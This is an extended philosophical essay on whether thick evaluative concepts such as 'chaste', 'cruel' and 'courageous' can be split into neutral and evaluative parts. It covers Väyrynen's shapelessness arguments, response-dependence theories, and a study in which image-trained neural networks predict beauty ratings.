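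An outsider who understood only the neutral part would know to look at the shares, but not whether to choose 60 and 60 or 80 and 40. For that she needs a grasp of thin evaluation, in this case of which pattern is good. Elstein and Hurka distinguish predicting what the villagers will call just, which requires knowing which patterns they think good, from knowing which distributions really are just, which requires knowing which patterns are good. An outsider who thinks the villagers are wrong about fairness could still predict what they will call just.

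Jonathan Dancy objected to Gibbard's version of this idea in *In Defense of Thick Concepts*. Gibbard had said that "lewd" has too little descriptive meaning to determine what it applies to. Dancy replied that he didn't understand how there could be too little. Any amount could be the whole meaning of some word, even a dull or useless one, so the descriptive part of a thick concept should be able to stand alone as a neutral concept.

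Elstein and Hurka agree that the description can stand alone, but deny that it would then apply to the same things as the whole concept. Without the evaluation, the neutral part of "distributively just" applies to every distribution, including one that gives all 120 coins to the man who did less work. This seems to answer Dancy. His point would count against the view that the descriptive part determines no extension, but Elstein and Hurka say only that it determines the wrong one. Dancy would need a different argument to show that thick concepts cannot be split.

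### An evaluation inside the description

Words for virtues need a further step, because using them often involves evaluating a person's goal as well as his act. In Elstein and Hurka's example, the Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous, while a man who refuses to give an armed robber a nickel is foolhardy. Both accept a risk of death, but the Spartans did so to protect Greek civilization and the man does so to keep five cents. Elstein and Hurka suggest that in such cases an act is courageous if it is good, the agent accepts harm or the risk of it for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm, and accepting it for such goods makes any act good.

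The analysis contains two judgments, one of the act as a whole and one, inside the description, of the act's purpose. Elstein and Hurka complain that McDowell and Williams considered only judgments of the whole act. The analysis also explains why the man who slaps crying babies so that he can read isn't courageous, since he accepts no harm to himself. And it explains some disagreements, such as whether a woman is courageous if she gives up her career to make a purely symbolic protest against something her company has done. People who value such gestures in themselves may call her courageous, and people who care only about results will call her foolhardy.

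Many people would call a Persian soldier at Thermopylae courageous even if they thought the invasion unjust and of no benefit to anyone. Elstein and Hurka may be able to allow this, because they say the concept of courage leaves open whether the goal must really be good or whether the agent need only blamelessly believe it is. But we might also admire a soldier who risks his life for a cause he should have known was bad. If that is courage, their analysis must tie courage less closely to good goals.

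The outsider would need to know which goals the villagers value and how much, and she may be able to learn this without hearing them talk about courage. Elstein and Hurka point out that if Greek civilization was worth dying for, it was also worth supporting in peacetime. She can therefore watch what the villagers save for, teach their children and rescue from a fire. If they risk their lives for a shrine, she can check whether they also repair its roof. This evidence would help her understand "courageous" in a way that a list of courageous acts would not.

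The analysis helps her less with "chaste". If the word means roughly that someone's sexual conduct is good because of some unspecified kind of restraint, she has to learn which kinds of restraint the villagers think good, which is almost the same problem as learning where they apply "chaste". The analysis explains why she finds the word difficult, but it moves the difficulty from the thick concept "chaste" to the thin concept "good". To judge the case of the widow's lodger, she still has to know what the villagers would think good or bad about the arrangement.

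An opponent might deny that "good" in the analysis of courage is the ordinary thin concept. Perhaps only someone who already understands courage can tell which goals are good in the relevant sense, and integrity requires another sense of "good". Elstein and Hurka reply that, on that view, a person could know that a goal was worth dying for and still wonder whether it was worth sticking to when distractions arose. It is much simpler to suppose that the same value, that of Greek civilization, made the Spartans' fighting courageous and would have made refusing a bribe to leave an act of integrity.

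Kirchin suggested another objection to Elstein and Hurka's account. Even someone who knew exactly which goals were good might need further evaluation, which no rule could capture, to tell which acts show integrity. Elstein and Hurka answer that their account already leaves room for some further evaluation. The neutral part of "integrity" specifies only that the person sticks to a goal that is somehow related to what is good, and evaluation has to determine the relation. They see no reason to think more is needed. But they call their analyses sketches, and they accept that answering an objection to splitting thick concepts isn't a positive argument for doing so.

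### Which accounts survive if the outsider fails

The observer's failure would prove different things depending on why she fails. Tactful acts might share a neutral pattern that is too complicated for her to find. This would still be a problem for Hare, who holds that the neutral part of the word's meaning guides speakers from case to case. A pattern that no careful observer can find is unlikely to be one that every competent speaker follows. Mackie's view would be safer, since he doesn't make the neutral classification part of what the word means.

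Elstein and Hurka can also accept this kind of failure. They assume that if certain features make one act or distribution good, they make any other with the same features good, so they must accept that there is a neutral pattern. But the meaning of the word doesn't reveal that pattern, so they can expect an outsider to miss it.

If the outsider fails because there is no neutral pattern, Elstein and Hurka have to give up the assumption that there is one, but they can keep the split. They describe an earlier analysis by Stephan Burton that doesn't need the assumption. On his account, a thing can be good because of its particular instance of a neutral feature, even though other instances of that feature make nothing good. Equality might make one division of the coins good and not another, with no narrower neutral description to separate the two. Elstein and Hurka also point out that if no rules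 capture "good", and thick concepts contain "good", then no rules will capture thick concepts either. So the lack of a rule for "courageous" is no evidence that the concept can't be split.

Roberts's revised formula for "tactful" also survives, and even requires that there be no statable rule. Blackburn's and Gibbard's accounts survive too, because neither philosopher thinks that a genuine concept has to follow a neutral kind. The outsider's failure would also not show whether the attitude belongs to a word's meaning or only to its tone. *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* argues that, in either case, the neutral part of a thick word's meaning can be expected to leave the word's extension open.

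The outsider's failure would also count against the views of some philosophers who reject the split. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that someone could consistently hold that "chaste" has no separable parts and yet applies to exactly the same things as some neutral concept. This view also implies that an outsider could in principle master the word by learning the neutral concept, so it would be false if she couldn't.

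The *Encyclopedia* also points out that testing the accounts that rely on thin evaluation would require an odd outsider, one who could not see the point of calling anything morally good, even in imagination. The woman in the village lacks only the villagers' concern with sexual conduct, so if she failed to learn "chaste", Elstein and Hurka could say that she understood "good" but had not discovered what the villagers think is good.

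## The view that the difficulty is not special to value

In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that the outsider who fails with "chaste" or "cruel" would have the same trouble with many words that have nothing to do with value. Everyone in the dispute over splitting value words treats her failure as a clue to the nature of value, but if he is right, we may learn something from it about words in general and very little about ethics.

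He first explains when outrunning occurs. Call a description *cruel*-free if someone could understand it without understanding "cruel", and suppose no such description picks out exactly the cruel acts. Then an outsider who has only *cruel*-free descriptions will sooner or later misclassify a new act. If "cruel" is evaluative, every neutral description is *cruel*-free, so no neutral description picks out exactly the cruel acts either. This explains the outsider's failure without mentioning value, and the same explanation works for any word that has no match in terms a person could understand without it.

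### Horses, colors, pains and limbs

Väyrynen's simplest examples are "horse" and "red". A large hoofed animal with a mane might be a zebra, and a foal born with three legs is still a horse. An outsider who had to work from such descriptions would lack the idea of the kind of animal that includes the foal and excludes the zebra. With "red", an outsider who couldn't see colors would lack the experience that makes ripe tomatoes and fire engines look alike. Telling her that red lies between orange and purple would help only if she already knew other colors.

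His next example is "painful". An outsider could record burns, headaches, cries and flinches, but some people hide their pain and others fake it. She would lack the idea of hurting, which is what a burn and a headache have in common.

The last example comes from morphology, the study of the form and structure of living things. Removing a gene may have no effect on an embryo, because other genes do the same job, while removing a small group of cells may badly disrupt its development. A structure such as a limb can therefore keep its role in the body while the underlying processes change. An outsider who recorded only genes and molecules would not know about that role, and might find nothing else that all limbs share.

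These examples don't all support Väyrynen equally well. Nobody can define "horse" in independent terms, yet a child learns the word from a few horses. The morphology outsider could catch up by studying whole embryos. But McDowell thinks his outsider would still misapply "chaste" after seeing plenty of chaste acts. The lack of a definition explains why she can't write down a rule, but not why the examples don't help her. "Red" and "painful" are better parallels, because an outsider may lack the capacity needed to learn them, as someone without compassion does with "cruel". They suggest that a word can be hard to learn without a particular sensibility even if it isn't evaluative.

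Roberts had anticipated part of this argument. She accepts that animals may share none of the features that make them animals. But she says "animal" still has a neutral shape because all animals share the neutral property of being an animal, whereas what cruel acts share is evaluative. Väyrynen replies that this assumes we already know "cruel" is evaluative. If it isn't, being cruel is a neutral similarity, just as being an animal is. The outsider would fail in either case, so her failure doesn't show which view is correct.

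Väyrynen's explanation has a gap, however. Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "courageous" uses "good" but not "courageous". If their analysis is correct, "courageous" has a match in independent terms, yet an outsider with only neutral terms could still fail to learn it. Väyrynen can say that the outsider's difficulty is with "good", since he thinks the most basic evaluative words also can't be fully captured by any description that avoids them. But then the outsider lacks a whole family of concepts, which looks more like a difficulty about value than about one word. He could answer that color concepts form a family too, and that someone who has never seen colors lacks all of them.

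### The dilemma and the comparison with the mind

Philosophers who call value concepts shapeless usually want to draw conclusions about ethics from this, and Väyrynen presents them with a dilemma. If concepts in many other fields are shapeless too, it is unclear why shapelessness should have dramatic consequences in ethics when it has none elsewhere. If only value concepts have a certain kind of shapelessness, its defenders need evidence for it, but their usual evidence, outrunning, also occurs with non-evaluative concepts.

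He supports the first half of the dilemma with a comparison from the philosophy of mind. Many philosophers think that different physical states can realize the same mental state. Pain might be one process in a human, another in an octopus and something electronic in a machine. Functionalists count all these states as pain because they play the same role: injury tends to cause them, and they tend to cause distress and attempts to escape. Donald Davidson's anomalous monism reaches a similar result on different grounds, holding that each particular mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event.

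On either view, pains might share no physical similarity and yet each pain could be entirely physical. There could also be rough laws, such as that burns usually hurt. So a philosopher can accept that "pain" is physically shapeless without concluding that the mind is more than the body. Väyrynen thinks the same should hold in ethics. Each cruel act might be cruel wholly because of its neutral features, even if cruel acts as a group have no neutral pattern.

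Reductive physicalists identify each kind of mental state with a kind of physical state, so they would be wrong if pains had no common physical pattern. Väyrynen grants that this would matter, but doubts that shapelessness is the best argument against them. Functionalists can say that pains share a causal role. An outsider who recorded the causes and effects of people's inner states might learn to recognize that role, whereas nobody has yet described in neutral terms a role that all cruel acts play. The comparison with pain is therefore good evidence that the lack of a common makeup is harmless, but weaker evidence that the lack of any neutral pattern would be.

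One could reply to the second half of the dilemma that neutral descriptions might fail to capture value words for two reasons, one that applies to many kinds of words and one that applies only to value. Väyrynen answers that nobody has identified a feature special to value, and that one explanation is simpler than two. Value may still have such a feature, but the failure of neutral descriptions to capture value words gives us no reason to believe that it does.

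### Concepts shaped by human interests

Jonathan Dancy and David Wiggins suggest a position between the view that the difficulty affects only value words and the view that it affects nearly all words. They think some concepts get their point from a human interest or concern, and that nobody can tell where such a concept applies without engaging with that concern. Value concepts are the clearest examples, and Väyrynen supposes that "funny", "tasty", "car" and "knife" also belong to this class. Knives, like tin openers, have in common what people use them for. On this view, the outsider's failure with "chaste" is still important because it shows that a human concern unifies the things the concept applies to.

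Väyrynen replies that this class is too small, because outrunning also affects concepts outside it. He doubts that "painful" reflects any specifically human interest, and the concepts of morphology plainly don't.

A defender could dispute the first example, since people care about few things more than pain. The example from morphology is harder to dismiss. One could say that biologists' curiosity about how bodies develop gives the concept of a limb its point. But if curiosity counts as an interest, physicists have it too, and hardly any concept falls outside the class. Kirchin concedes that arguably all concepts reflect our interests, but he says evaluative concepts differ because the interests behind them make these concepts impossible to capture in neutral terms. That may be so, but that is the claim outrunning was supposed to support. Kirchin also reports that Dancy later extended the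 point to any concept that applies to a thing because other concepts apply to it, which would include "animal" and many others.

### If McDowell welcomes the generality

McDowell could accept all of Väyrynen's examples and add more. He had already argued that even a pupil adding 2 relies on a trained sense of how to go on. Perhaps every practice of using words is governed only by its own standards and needs no justification that an outsider could understand. Väyrynen calls this position quietism. A quietist about everything could say that shapelessness has important consequences in ethics, and the same consequences in arithmetic and biology.

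Väyrynen first replies that quietism and shapelessness have little to do with each other. Quietists usually want to defend a modest realism about some subject, such as morality. Shapelessness concerns only which things a word applies to, so someone who denies that there are moral facts can still accept that the things we call cruel have no neutral pattern. He also notes that people have debated whether biology reduces to more basic sciences without first asking whether an outsider to biology could pick out its kinds.

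His second, more cautious reply is that even if the first fails, philosophers must accept quietism about every subject to draw their conclusions about ethics from shapelessness. Apart from McDowell, few of them have shown any wish to do that.

This second reply is more persuasive, though it won't trouble McDowell. Lang's objection to the number series is a problem for him, and it applies here too. The more McDowell insists that all words depend on initiation into a practice, the less he can conclude from the outsider's failure with "chaste".

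### Context and unspecific meanings

An outsider might also fail because she has overlooked the context in which people use a word. An old bumblebee is younger than a young redwood. Someone who studied a mixed list of things called old, without knowing what each was being compared with, would find no age that separated them from everything else. Within one context the pattern is simple, because everything above a certain age counts as old.

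Väyrynen points out that what many value words apply to varies with context. Suppose the villagers call a laborer generous for giving a neighbor two coins, but don't call a landowner generous for giving twenty. An observer who records only the amounts will see no clear pattern until she also records each giver's wealth. Many such words have an extension only relative to a context, which philosophers overlook when they ask whether an outsider could master "the" extension of a value word.

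*Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* uses the example of "selfish". Roughly, a selfish person prefers his own happiness to a greater happiness for others, but the word's meaning doesn't specify how much greater. A woman about to spend £100 on shoes can sensibly wonder whether it would be selfish not to send the money to famine relief. Suppose that in some conversation the limit on the difference is 10 units of happiness. A man who chooses 10 units for himself over 11 for others isn't selfish by that standard, because the difference is only 1. If he chooses 10 for himself over 25 for others, the difference is 15 and he is selfish. Someone could apply this standard by subtraction, without understanding the word "selfish".

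Other words combine several scales. How painful a day is depends on how long the pain lasts and how intense it is. Suppose someone has eight hours of pain at level 3 on Monday and two hours at level 9 on Tuesday. Multiplying hours by level gives 24 for Monday and 18 for Tuesday, so Monday is more painful if total pain matters most, but Tuesday is more painful if intensity does. The meaning of "painful" doesn't settle how to weigh duration against intensity, so even "more painful than" can apply differently in different contexts. "Courageous" involves more scales, including the likelihood and severity of harm, the value of the goal and the person's resistance to fear.

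This gives Väyrynen an answer to Dancy and Gibbard, who both stress how little the descriptive part of a thick word settles. Dancy concludes that evaluation must help determine where the word applies. But "something to do with height" doesn't settle who is tall either, and nobody thinks evaluation has to fill that gap. Some meanings are also unspecific. A rule against vehicles in the park doesn't settle whether it covers a jeep that is part of a war memorial, and the ordinary concept of an athlete doesn't settle whether racehorses count.

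Evaluation often helps to fill the gap, and Väyrynen denies only that it has to. Psychologists could choose a cutoff for selfish behavior in an experiment without considering whether such behavior is wrong. Someone who recommends responding to terrorism with "focused brutality" may be misguided, but he doesn't seem to misunderstand the word "brutality".

Roberts suggests a difference that this account may miss. When people need an answer, they can usually settle a dispute about a neutral word by decree. The park authority can settle whether the jeep is a vehicle by announcing that it is not, but a government could not settle whether flogging is cruel in the same way. Väyrynen speculates that much of the disagreement about value words is about which standard fits the context, as when people argue over what counts as tall around here. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a decree can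 settle disputes about neutral words but not disputes about value words.

He also thinks that once a context fixes the relevant qualities and their weights, value words will often follow a neutral pattern. If a hiring committee agrees to rank clarity and originality above rigor and carefulness, its members can then judge whether new candidates are good philosophers. But an outsider who knew this ranking would still have to recognize clear, original and rigorous work, and those words look evaluative themselves. "Courageous" raises the same problem, since one of its scales is the value of the goal. The claim is most convincing for "selfish", but even there the villagers may set the limit by what they consider wrong, so an observer who knew what kind of limit to look for might still not know where they had set it.

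### What follows if the outsider fails

On Väyrynen's view, the observer may well fail to learn "chaste" from her notebook, but her failure wouldn't show that the word is entirely evaluative, or even that evaluation is part of its meaning. We need separate evidence for either claim, such as whether someone can coherently agree that an act was selfish while doubting that it was bad in any way.

The outsider's failure also wouldn't show that ethics lacks principles. Even if particularism depends on the shapelessness thesis, as Tsu holds, someone can accept the thesis without being a particularist. One principle might be that tormenting an animal for fun is cruel, other things being equal, and another that leaving someone out in order to humiliate him is. Many such principles could be true even if the conditions they mention had nothing neutral in common. They would allow exceptions, so they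 wouldn't give the outsider a mechanical test, and they wouldn't provide a single formula for cruelty.

Values could still be natural. Many naturalists hold that goodness is a natural property that only evaluative words can pick out, much as perhaps only morphological terms can pick out limbs. The strong reading of the shapelessness thesis does threaten reductive naturalism, but the outsider's failure to predict people's verdicts is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because reductive naturalists can question those verdicts. If a neutral theory of goodness fits most of what people call good but conflicts with the rest, a reductive naturalist may conclude that people have been wrong about the rest.

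## Whether facts about people's reactions may be used

So far the observer in the village has looked for something that chaste acts have in common. She could instead study how the villagers react. Their winces at one arrangement and smiles at another are natural facts too, and she can record them without judging anyone.

Suppose a woman with no sense of humor wants to predict which jokes a comedy club's audience will call funny. She may find nothing that the successful jokes share. But she can predict a good deal if she learns that this audience enjoys jokes about lawyers, tires of any subject after two minutes and goes quiet when someone mentions illness. She treats laughter as an event with causes.

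The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes identifying a humorous response from explaining what makes an object funny, and calls the latter the "Holy Grail" of humor studies. An outsider who can recognize amusement has done only the easier task. She can measure an audience's reaction by playing each new joke to them, but to predict it she needs a model of the audience that starts from a neutral description of the joke. An accurate model would be a neutral rule for what these people laugh at, even if the jokes they laughed at had nothing in common apart from their effect on this audience.

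### The general formula

Many philosophers think "funny" is a response-dependent concept, a term that Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, traces to Mark Johnston. The general formula is:

*x is V if and only if x would draw response R from suitable people in suitable conditions.*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* points out that most ways of filling in this formula are absurd, such as the theory that wrong acts are those that would make J. Edgar Hoover snicker early in the day.

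A true formula of this kind doesn't guarantee that the concept is response-dependent. Square things look square to people with good eyesight in good light, but they would be square whatever anyone saw. As Yates explains it, Crispin Wright's idea is that viewers' judgments help to determine which things are red but only reflect which things are square.

"Suitable" also can't mean "whatever it takes to get the right answer", because then every concept would pass. For example, a shape is circular if and only if perfect detectors of circles would call it circular. The outsider also can't use such a formula in practice. If she is told only that funny things amuse people who are good at recognizing funny things, she can't find those people without already knowing what is funny.

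### Red

The outsider can define "red" entirely in neutral terms. Something is red if and only if, in daylight, it would give people with ordinary color vision the kind of experience that ripe tomatoes give them. A color-blind woman could show a scarf to twelve people in daylight and ask whether its color matches a tomato's. If eleven say yes and the twelfth, who is wearing green glasses, says no, she has a neutral reason to discard his answer, since the glasses also change what he reports about many other things.

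The color-blind woman can learn which answers to discard by watching how people settle disagreements. According to Philip Pettit, whose theory Yates summarizes, people who disagree about a color withhold judgment and look for the cause. They come to treat conditions that regularly cause such disagreements as abnormal. Normal conditions are those "fit to survive practices of resolving discrepancies". She can record these practices without deciding for herself whose vision is better.

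### Funny

The matching formula is that something is funny if and only if it would amuse suitable people in suitable conditions. Amusement is harder to identify than laughter, because people can laugh without being amused, such as when someone tickles them or their employer tells a joke. Wright thinks that someone who lacked the concept of being funny couldn't be amused. If so, the formula can't explain the concept to someone who lacks it, but an outsider might still learn to detect amusement from examples.

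Most of the conditions are easy to state. For instance, Kölbel's *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise* requires that the person be awake, sober and not depressed. The outsider could add that the person must understand the language and not have heard the joke before.

Choosing the people is much harder. Suppose 100 sober people hear a joke about a man with a stammer, and 70 are amused. If "suitable" means statistically normal, the joke is funny. But some of the other 30 say that only people with a crude sense of humor would laugh at it, and some of the 70 call their critics prigs. The outsider can't settle this by counting, because each side denies that the other judges well. The man in green glasses will probably accept correction when he takes them off, but the two sides may hear all their opponents' arguments and still react as before. "Suitable" now seems to mean "having a good sense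 of humor", which is an evaluation.

The same problem arises for moral concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* presents it as a version of the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them. If we pick out the suitable judges in evaluative terms, we assume some of the facts about value that their reactions were supposed to determine, but if we pick them out in neutral terms, it is unclear why their reactions should have any authority.

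Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952) is the best-known attempt to describe a judge in neutral terms. This imaginary judge knows every non-moral fact, vividly imagines what everything would be like, and is impartial, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth chose these traits by asking which judges people actually disqualify, and an outsider could do the same through fieldwork.

Richard Brandt objected that two such judges might still react in opposite ways to the same act because they were brought up differently. Russ Shafer-Landau worries that ideal observers described in neutral terms might approve of something like ethnic cleansing, although he admits he has no decisive argument that every neutral description would allow this. Brandt's objection is more serious for the outsider, because if ideal judges can still disagree due to upbringing, she has to decide which upbringing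 to give them, just as she had to decide whose sense of humor to trust.

### Causing and meriting a response

In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), John McDowell compares values with colors but says they differ in one way. A red thing only has to look red to people, whereas a valuable thing has to be "such as to merit" a certain attitude. A brilliant joke may deserve laughter but get none from a tired crowd, and tickling makes people laugh without giving them anything to find funny. In *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?* (2001), Cuneo summarizes McDowell's proposal as the view that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents.

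David Wiggins defended a related view in *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987). He thinks we can't identify the relevant response without mentioning the property it responds to. On his view, amusement differs from other pleasant feelings because it is a response to something as funny, and something is funny because it merits amusement. McDowell calls the property and the response "siblings", since neither comes first. Both philosophers accept that the resulting formula is circular because they want to show how the two concepts are related, not to define either in neutral terms.

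Wiggins can also explain how people with very different moral theories share the concept of wrongness. A utilitarian and a Kantian may agree about all the neutral facts about a lie but disagree about whether it merits disapproval. An outsider who equated "wrong" with either theory's neutral test would have to say that the other theory's follower misunderstood the word.

The question of whether merit adds anything beyond causes also affects McDowell's reply to J. L. Mackie, who argued that objective values would be very strange. In *Values vs. secondary qualities*, López de Sa (2006) finds two interpretations of that reply. On one, McDowell keeps realism about values but doesn't adequately answer Mackie. On the other, he answers Mackie but puts realism at risk.

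### Learning merit from causes

The observer can easily discover which acts cause the villagers to feel admiration or shame. To learn what merits these feelings, she also has to know which reasons for a feeling are relevant. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson point out that a feeling can be appropriate in some way without being merited, and the reverse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dictator will kill a hundred people unless you admire him. This gives you an excellent reason to admire him if you can, but it doesn't make him admirable. Conversely, a colleague's promotion may be enviable even if it would be petty to envy her.

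D'Arms and Jacobson's solution is to ask how an emotion presents its object. Envy presents a rival as having something desirable, so the relevant reasons concern what the rival has and how desirable it is. Their book *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), which Yao (2024) discusses in *Priorities*, gives a fuller account. They hold that some emotions, including anger, disgust and shame, are natural psychological kinds. They study what typically triggers anger, what it feels like and what it makes people do, and conclude that it presents something as an offense. They leave the question of what really counts as an offense to ethical argument.

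If this works, an outsider could learn from psychology what kind of reason bears on anger. But Yao argues that interpreting the evidence already requires ethical judgment. Anger might be a response to offenses, wrongdoing, obstruction or being in someone's power. To choose among these, we have to decide which cases of anger are misplaced.

Yao discusses an example in which Ben is ashamed that his parents were poor immigrants, and Beth tells him that he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson think Beth's reply is irrelevant to whether his shame is fitting. Yao thinks Beth may mean that people's self-esteem should depend only on what they are responsible for, in which case her reply is relevant. Yao traces such difficulties to McDowell's idea that nobody can grasp a concept such as "shameful" without at least partly adopting the values that give the concept its point.

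This is a good objection to using psychology to establish what is shameful. It is weaker against using psychology to predict what people will call shameful, because Beth's views about responsibility are facts about her. An outsider can notice that Beth excuses people for things they can't help and predict that she won't call Ben's background shameful. An outsider can therefore learn what people *think* merits shame by studying causes. To conclude that it does merit shame, the outsider also needs a reason to trust their judgment, and can't get one from more records of their reactions.

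### When a whole community is wrong

Suppose that nearly every free adult in a town in 1800 says slavery is permissible. An outsider could usually predict correctly that the next free adult will say the same. But slavery is wrong, so these adults are mistaken. Enslaved people in the town might also give very different answers, and if the outsider leaves them out of her sample, she has already chosen who counts as a suitable judge.

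A formula that counts an act as right if normal people would approve of it gives the wrong result when normal people would approve of something wrong. C. D. Broad objected that if we all came to approve of slavery, we would have become worse people and slavery would still be wrong. Simon Blackburn makes the same point about cruelty to animals, saying that if everyone came to accept it, this would only mean that "everyone has deteriorated".

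One repair is to tie the concept to the reactions normal people *actually* have now. Yates illustrates this with a surgical operation that swaps everyone's experiences of red and green. Grass would then look red, but under the repaired formula it would still be green, because our present experiences settle what "green" applies to. The repair stops values from changing when people's reactions change, but it can't correct reactions that are already mistaken, since the free adults of 1800 could have tied "right" to their own reactions in the same way.

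Some idealization is therefore needed to correct people's reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests starting from normal sentiments, such as a strong desire not to be at the mercy of other people's good will. Slaveholders presumably had this desire for themselves. If they had considered slavery impartially and with full knowledge of what it was like, they might have disapproved of it.

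Peter Railton opposes tying moral concepts to our present reactions. He imagines a future in which people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Ethan, the man he was cloned from, and a stranger named Bill. Neither Ed nor Ethan knows of their connection, and Ed would find talking to Bill more rewarding. Railton thinks it would be better for Ed to talk to Bill, even though we may feel that he should talk to Ethan. He concludes that "good" is more like "bitter" than "red", since what tastes bitter to one person may taste sweet to another. This reasoning is persuasive about what would fulfill Ed, but much less so about slavery, where the people who approve are not the ones who suffer.

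### Whether an outsider could foresee the revision

In 1800 an outsider could have studied how the townspeople argued as well as what they concluded. Suppose she noticed that they refused to let a man judge a case if he had money at stake, and that they condemned other towns for treating similar people differently. Suppose she also saw that the men who defended slavery most confidently profited from it. She might then predict, without having any moral view of her own, that slavery's defenders would find their position increasingly hard to maintain.

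People can remove an inconsistency in their judgments in more than one way. Suppose the villagers excuse affairs by married men but condemn affairs by married women. When someone complains, they may condemn both, excuse both or invent a difference between the two. The observer has to know which judgment they will give up, so she should record how firmly they hold each one and what they gave up in earlier disputes.

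People also change their minds for reasons that a record of arguments would omit. McDowell thinks coming to appreciate a new reason may be more like conversion than deduction. Ross and Turner compare it to the training that lets someone hear jazz as more than noise. A model of the villagers could in principle include such changes, but the observer may have few examples to learn from, and the villagers may not expect the changes either.

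Even a correct forecast might describe a change for the worse. If the outsider predicts that in fifty years the villagers will no longer object to whipping dogs, she has predicted how they will use "cruel", but she hasn't shown that whipping dogs is harmless. An ideal observer theorist could tell her to ignore changes that depend on ignorance or partiality. David Enoch objects that there is no good reason to prefer informed, impartial reactions unless they are better guides to moral facts that don't depend on reactions. A follower of Hume can answer that people correct their reactions because they would otherwise constantly contradict one another. The outsider can apply the corrections without settling this dispute, but whether her results are morally correct depends on who is right.

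### Tasty, funny and wrong

With "tasty", there may be no further question about which community is right. Kölbel calls such concepts judge-dependent. A person can correctly call a food tasty if and only if *she* would enjoy tasting it under favorable conditions. If Ana enjoys olives and Tom doesn't, Ana can correctly call them tasty and Tom can correctly deny it. An outsider who knows how each of them would respond has nothing more to learn about whether olives are tasty.

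People can still make mistakes. Tom may call a soup tasteless because he has a cold. Kölbel also describes people who persuade themselves that something is beautiful because an influential person said so, although they aren't disposed to delight in it. An outsider who could measure their delight might know better than they do whether they are applying the concept correctly.

Kölbel treats "funny", "beautiful" and "elegant" like "tasty". He explains agreement about beauty partly by people's similar psychology and education, and he allows that experts can notice features of a painting that other people miss. On his view, the 70 people who laughed at the joke about the stammer and the 30 who didn't could all be right. Doerfler (2012), in *A Comedy of Errors*, argues instead that whether something is funny doesn't vary with people's senses of humor, even though their judgments differ widely.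 If he is right, the outsider could know everyone's reactions and still have to find out who is mistaken.

The model for "tasty" fits moral concepts badly. If "cruel" worked that way, two villagers arguing over whether chaining up a dog is cruel could both be right, and would have nothing to argue about. Jesse Prinz holds that an act is wrong if some observer has a lasting disposition to disapprove of it, and right if some observer has one to approve of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that almost every act, including female genital cutting, would then be both right and wrong. People who condemn this practice don't think they are merely reporting a difference in taste, and would not withdraw their criticism on learning that its defenders sincerely approve.

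### Which facts each side allows

Sibley and McDowell are mainly concerned with the neutral features of the objects and acts that people judge. The only reactions McDowell's outsider can use are the villagers' past verdicts. Jackson's complete neutral descriptions of possible worlds, by contrast, include everyone's laughter, disgust and upbringing. Jackson's facts could therefore contain a pattern even if kind acts, considered apart from people's reactions, shared no pattern.

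Those who accept a neutral formula for response-dependent concepts take "natural facts alone" to mean the features of acts together with how people respond to them, or would respond if informed and impartial. McDowell and Wiggins can agree that these facts are natural and that an outsider might use them to predict what insiders will say. But they deny that the facts include which responses are merited, so on their view the outsider would still have to judge that for herself.

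## How well neutral features predict value judgments in practice

Hare thought an outsider could predict where people would apply "kind", and McDowell doubted it, but neither tested anyone. Researchers have since trained computer programs to predict which pictures people find beautiful and which acts they blame. A program has no taste or compassion, so it could serve as the outsider if the features it is given are neutral.

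### What a fair test needs

The input must not contain value words. If the village observer writes "he humiliated his brother" in her notebook, she can guess that people will call the act cruel without having found any neutral pattern, because "humiliated" already implies a negative judgment.

The test cases also have to differ from the training cases in ways that might matter. The learner who adopted the "teeth only" rule would keep judging cases with calm children correctly, so only cases with upset children would reveal her mistake.

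Scoring a program's value judgments is hard because people disagree about which acts are wrong. Researchers usually score a program against human judgments, which have to be stable because no program could match two groups of people who answer differently. It also helps to know how well a program would do by always giving the most common answer. If 90 of the 100 acts in a test are not cruel, a program that always answers "not cruel" is right 90% of the time.

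Researchers have tried to predict value judgments from three kinds of input. An image, or a measurement such as average color, contains no value words. A written description can be neutral too, but its author has chosen what to mention, and someone who mentions that a child had been crying has already noticed that the child's mood might matter. In ordinary text from books and websites, people often call things cruel, kind or beautiful, so a program trained on it is not learning from natural facts alone.

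### Beauty ratings from images

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) came close to meeting these conditions in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*. They used artificial neural networks, programs that convert an image into long lists of numbers. Engineers had trained 72 of these networks to recognize objects in photographs, without any information about what anyone found beautiful.

The main test used 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes, which 751 people had rated for beauty. To predict each photograph's average rating, the researchers used the weights that best linked a network's numbers to the average ratings of the other 899. On average, the predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the real ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

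To find out how high a score was possible, the researchers repeatedly split the raters into two halves and compared the average ratings of each half. These correlated at 0.99, so the group's taste was very stable. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, which is about 0.56 for the average network (0.746²) and 0.98 for the raters (0.989²). The first is 57% of the second, so the average network accounted for 57% of the differences in beauty that a fresh group of raters would also have found. The best network trained only on images accounted for 73%, averaged over two sets of beauty ratings and ratings of how pleasant and how arousing the pictures were.

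A single rater's scores also correlated at about 0.75 with the average of everyone else's, so the networks predicted the group's taste about as well as a typical member did. This is strong evidence that something without taste can predict aesthetic judgments at least to some extent, though Sibley never denied this.

But the raters gave a general verdict on each picture. Nobody asked them whether a vase was delicate or merely insipid, which is the kind of distinction Sibley thought rules would miss. A network could predict beauty ratings well by separating sunsets from rubbish heaps and still be unable to tell a delicate vase from an insipid one.

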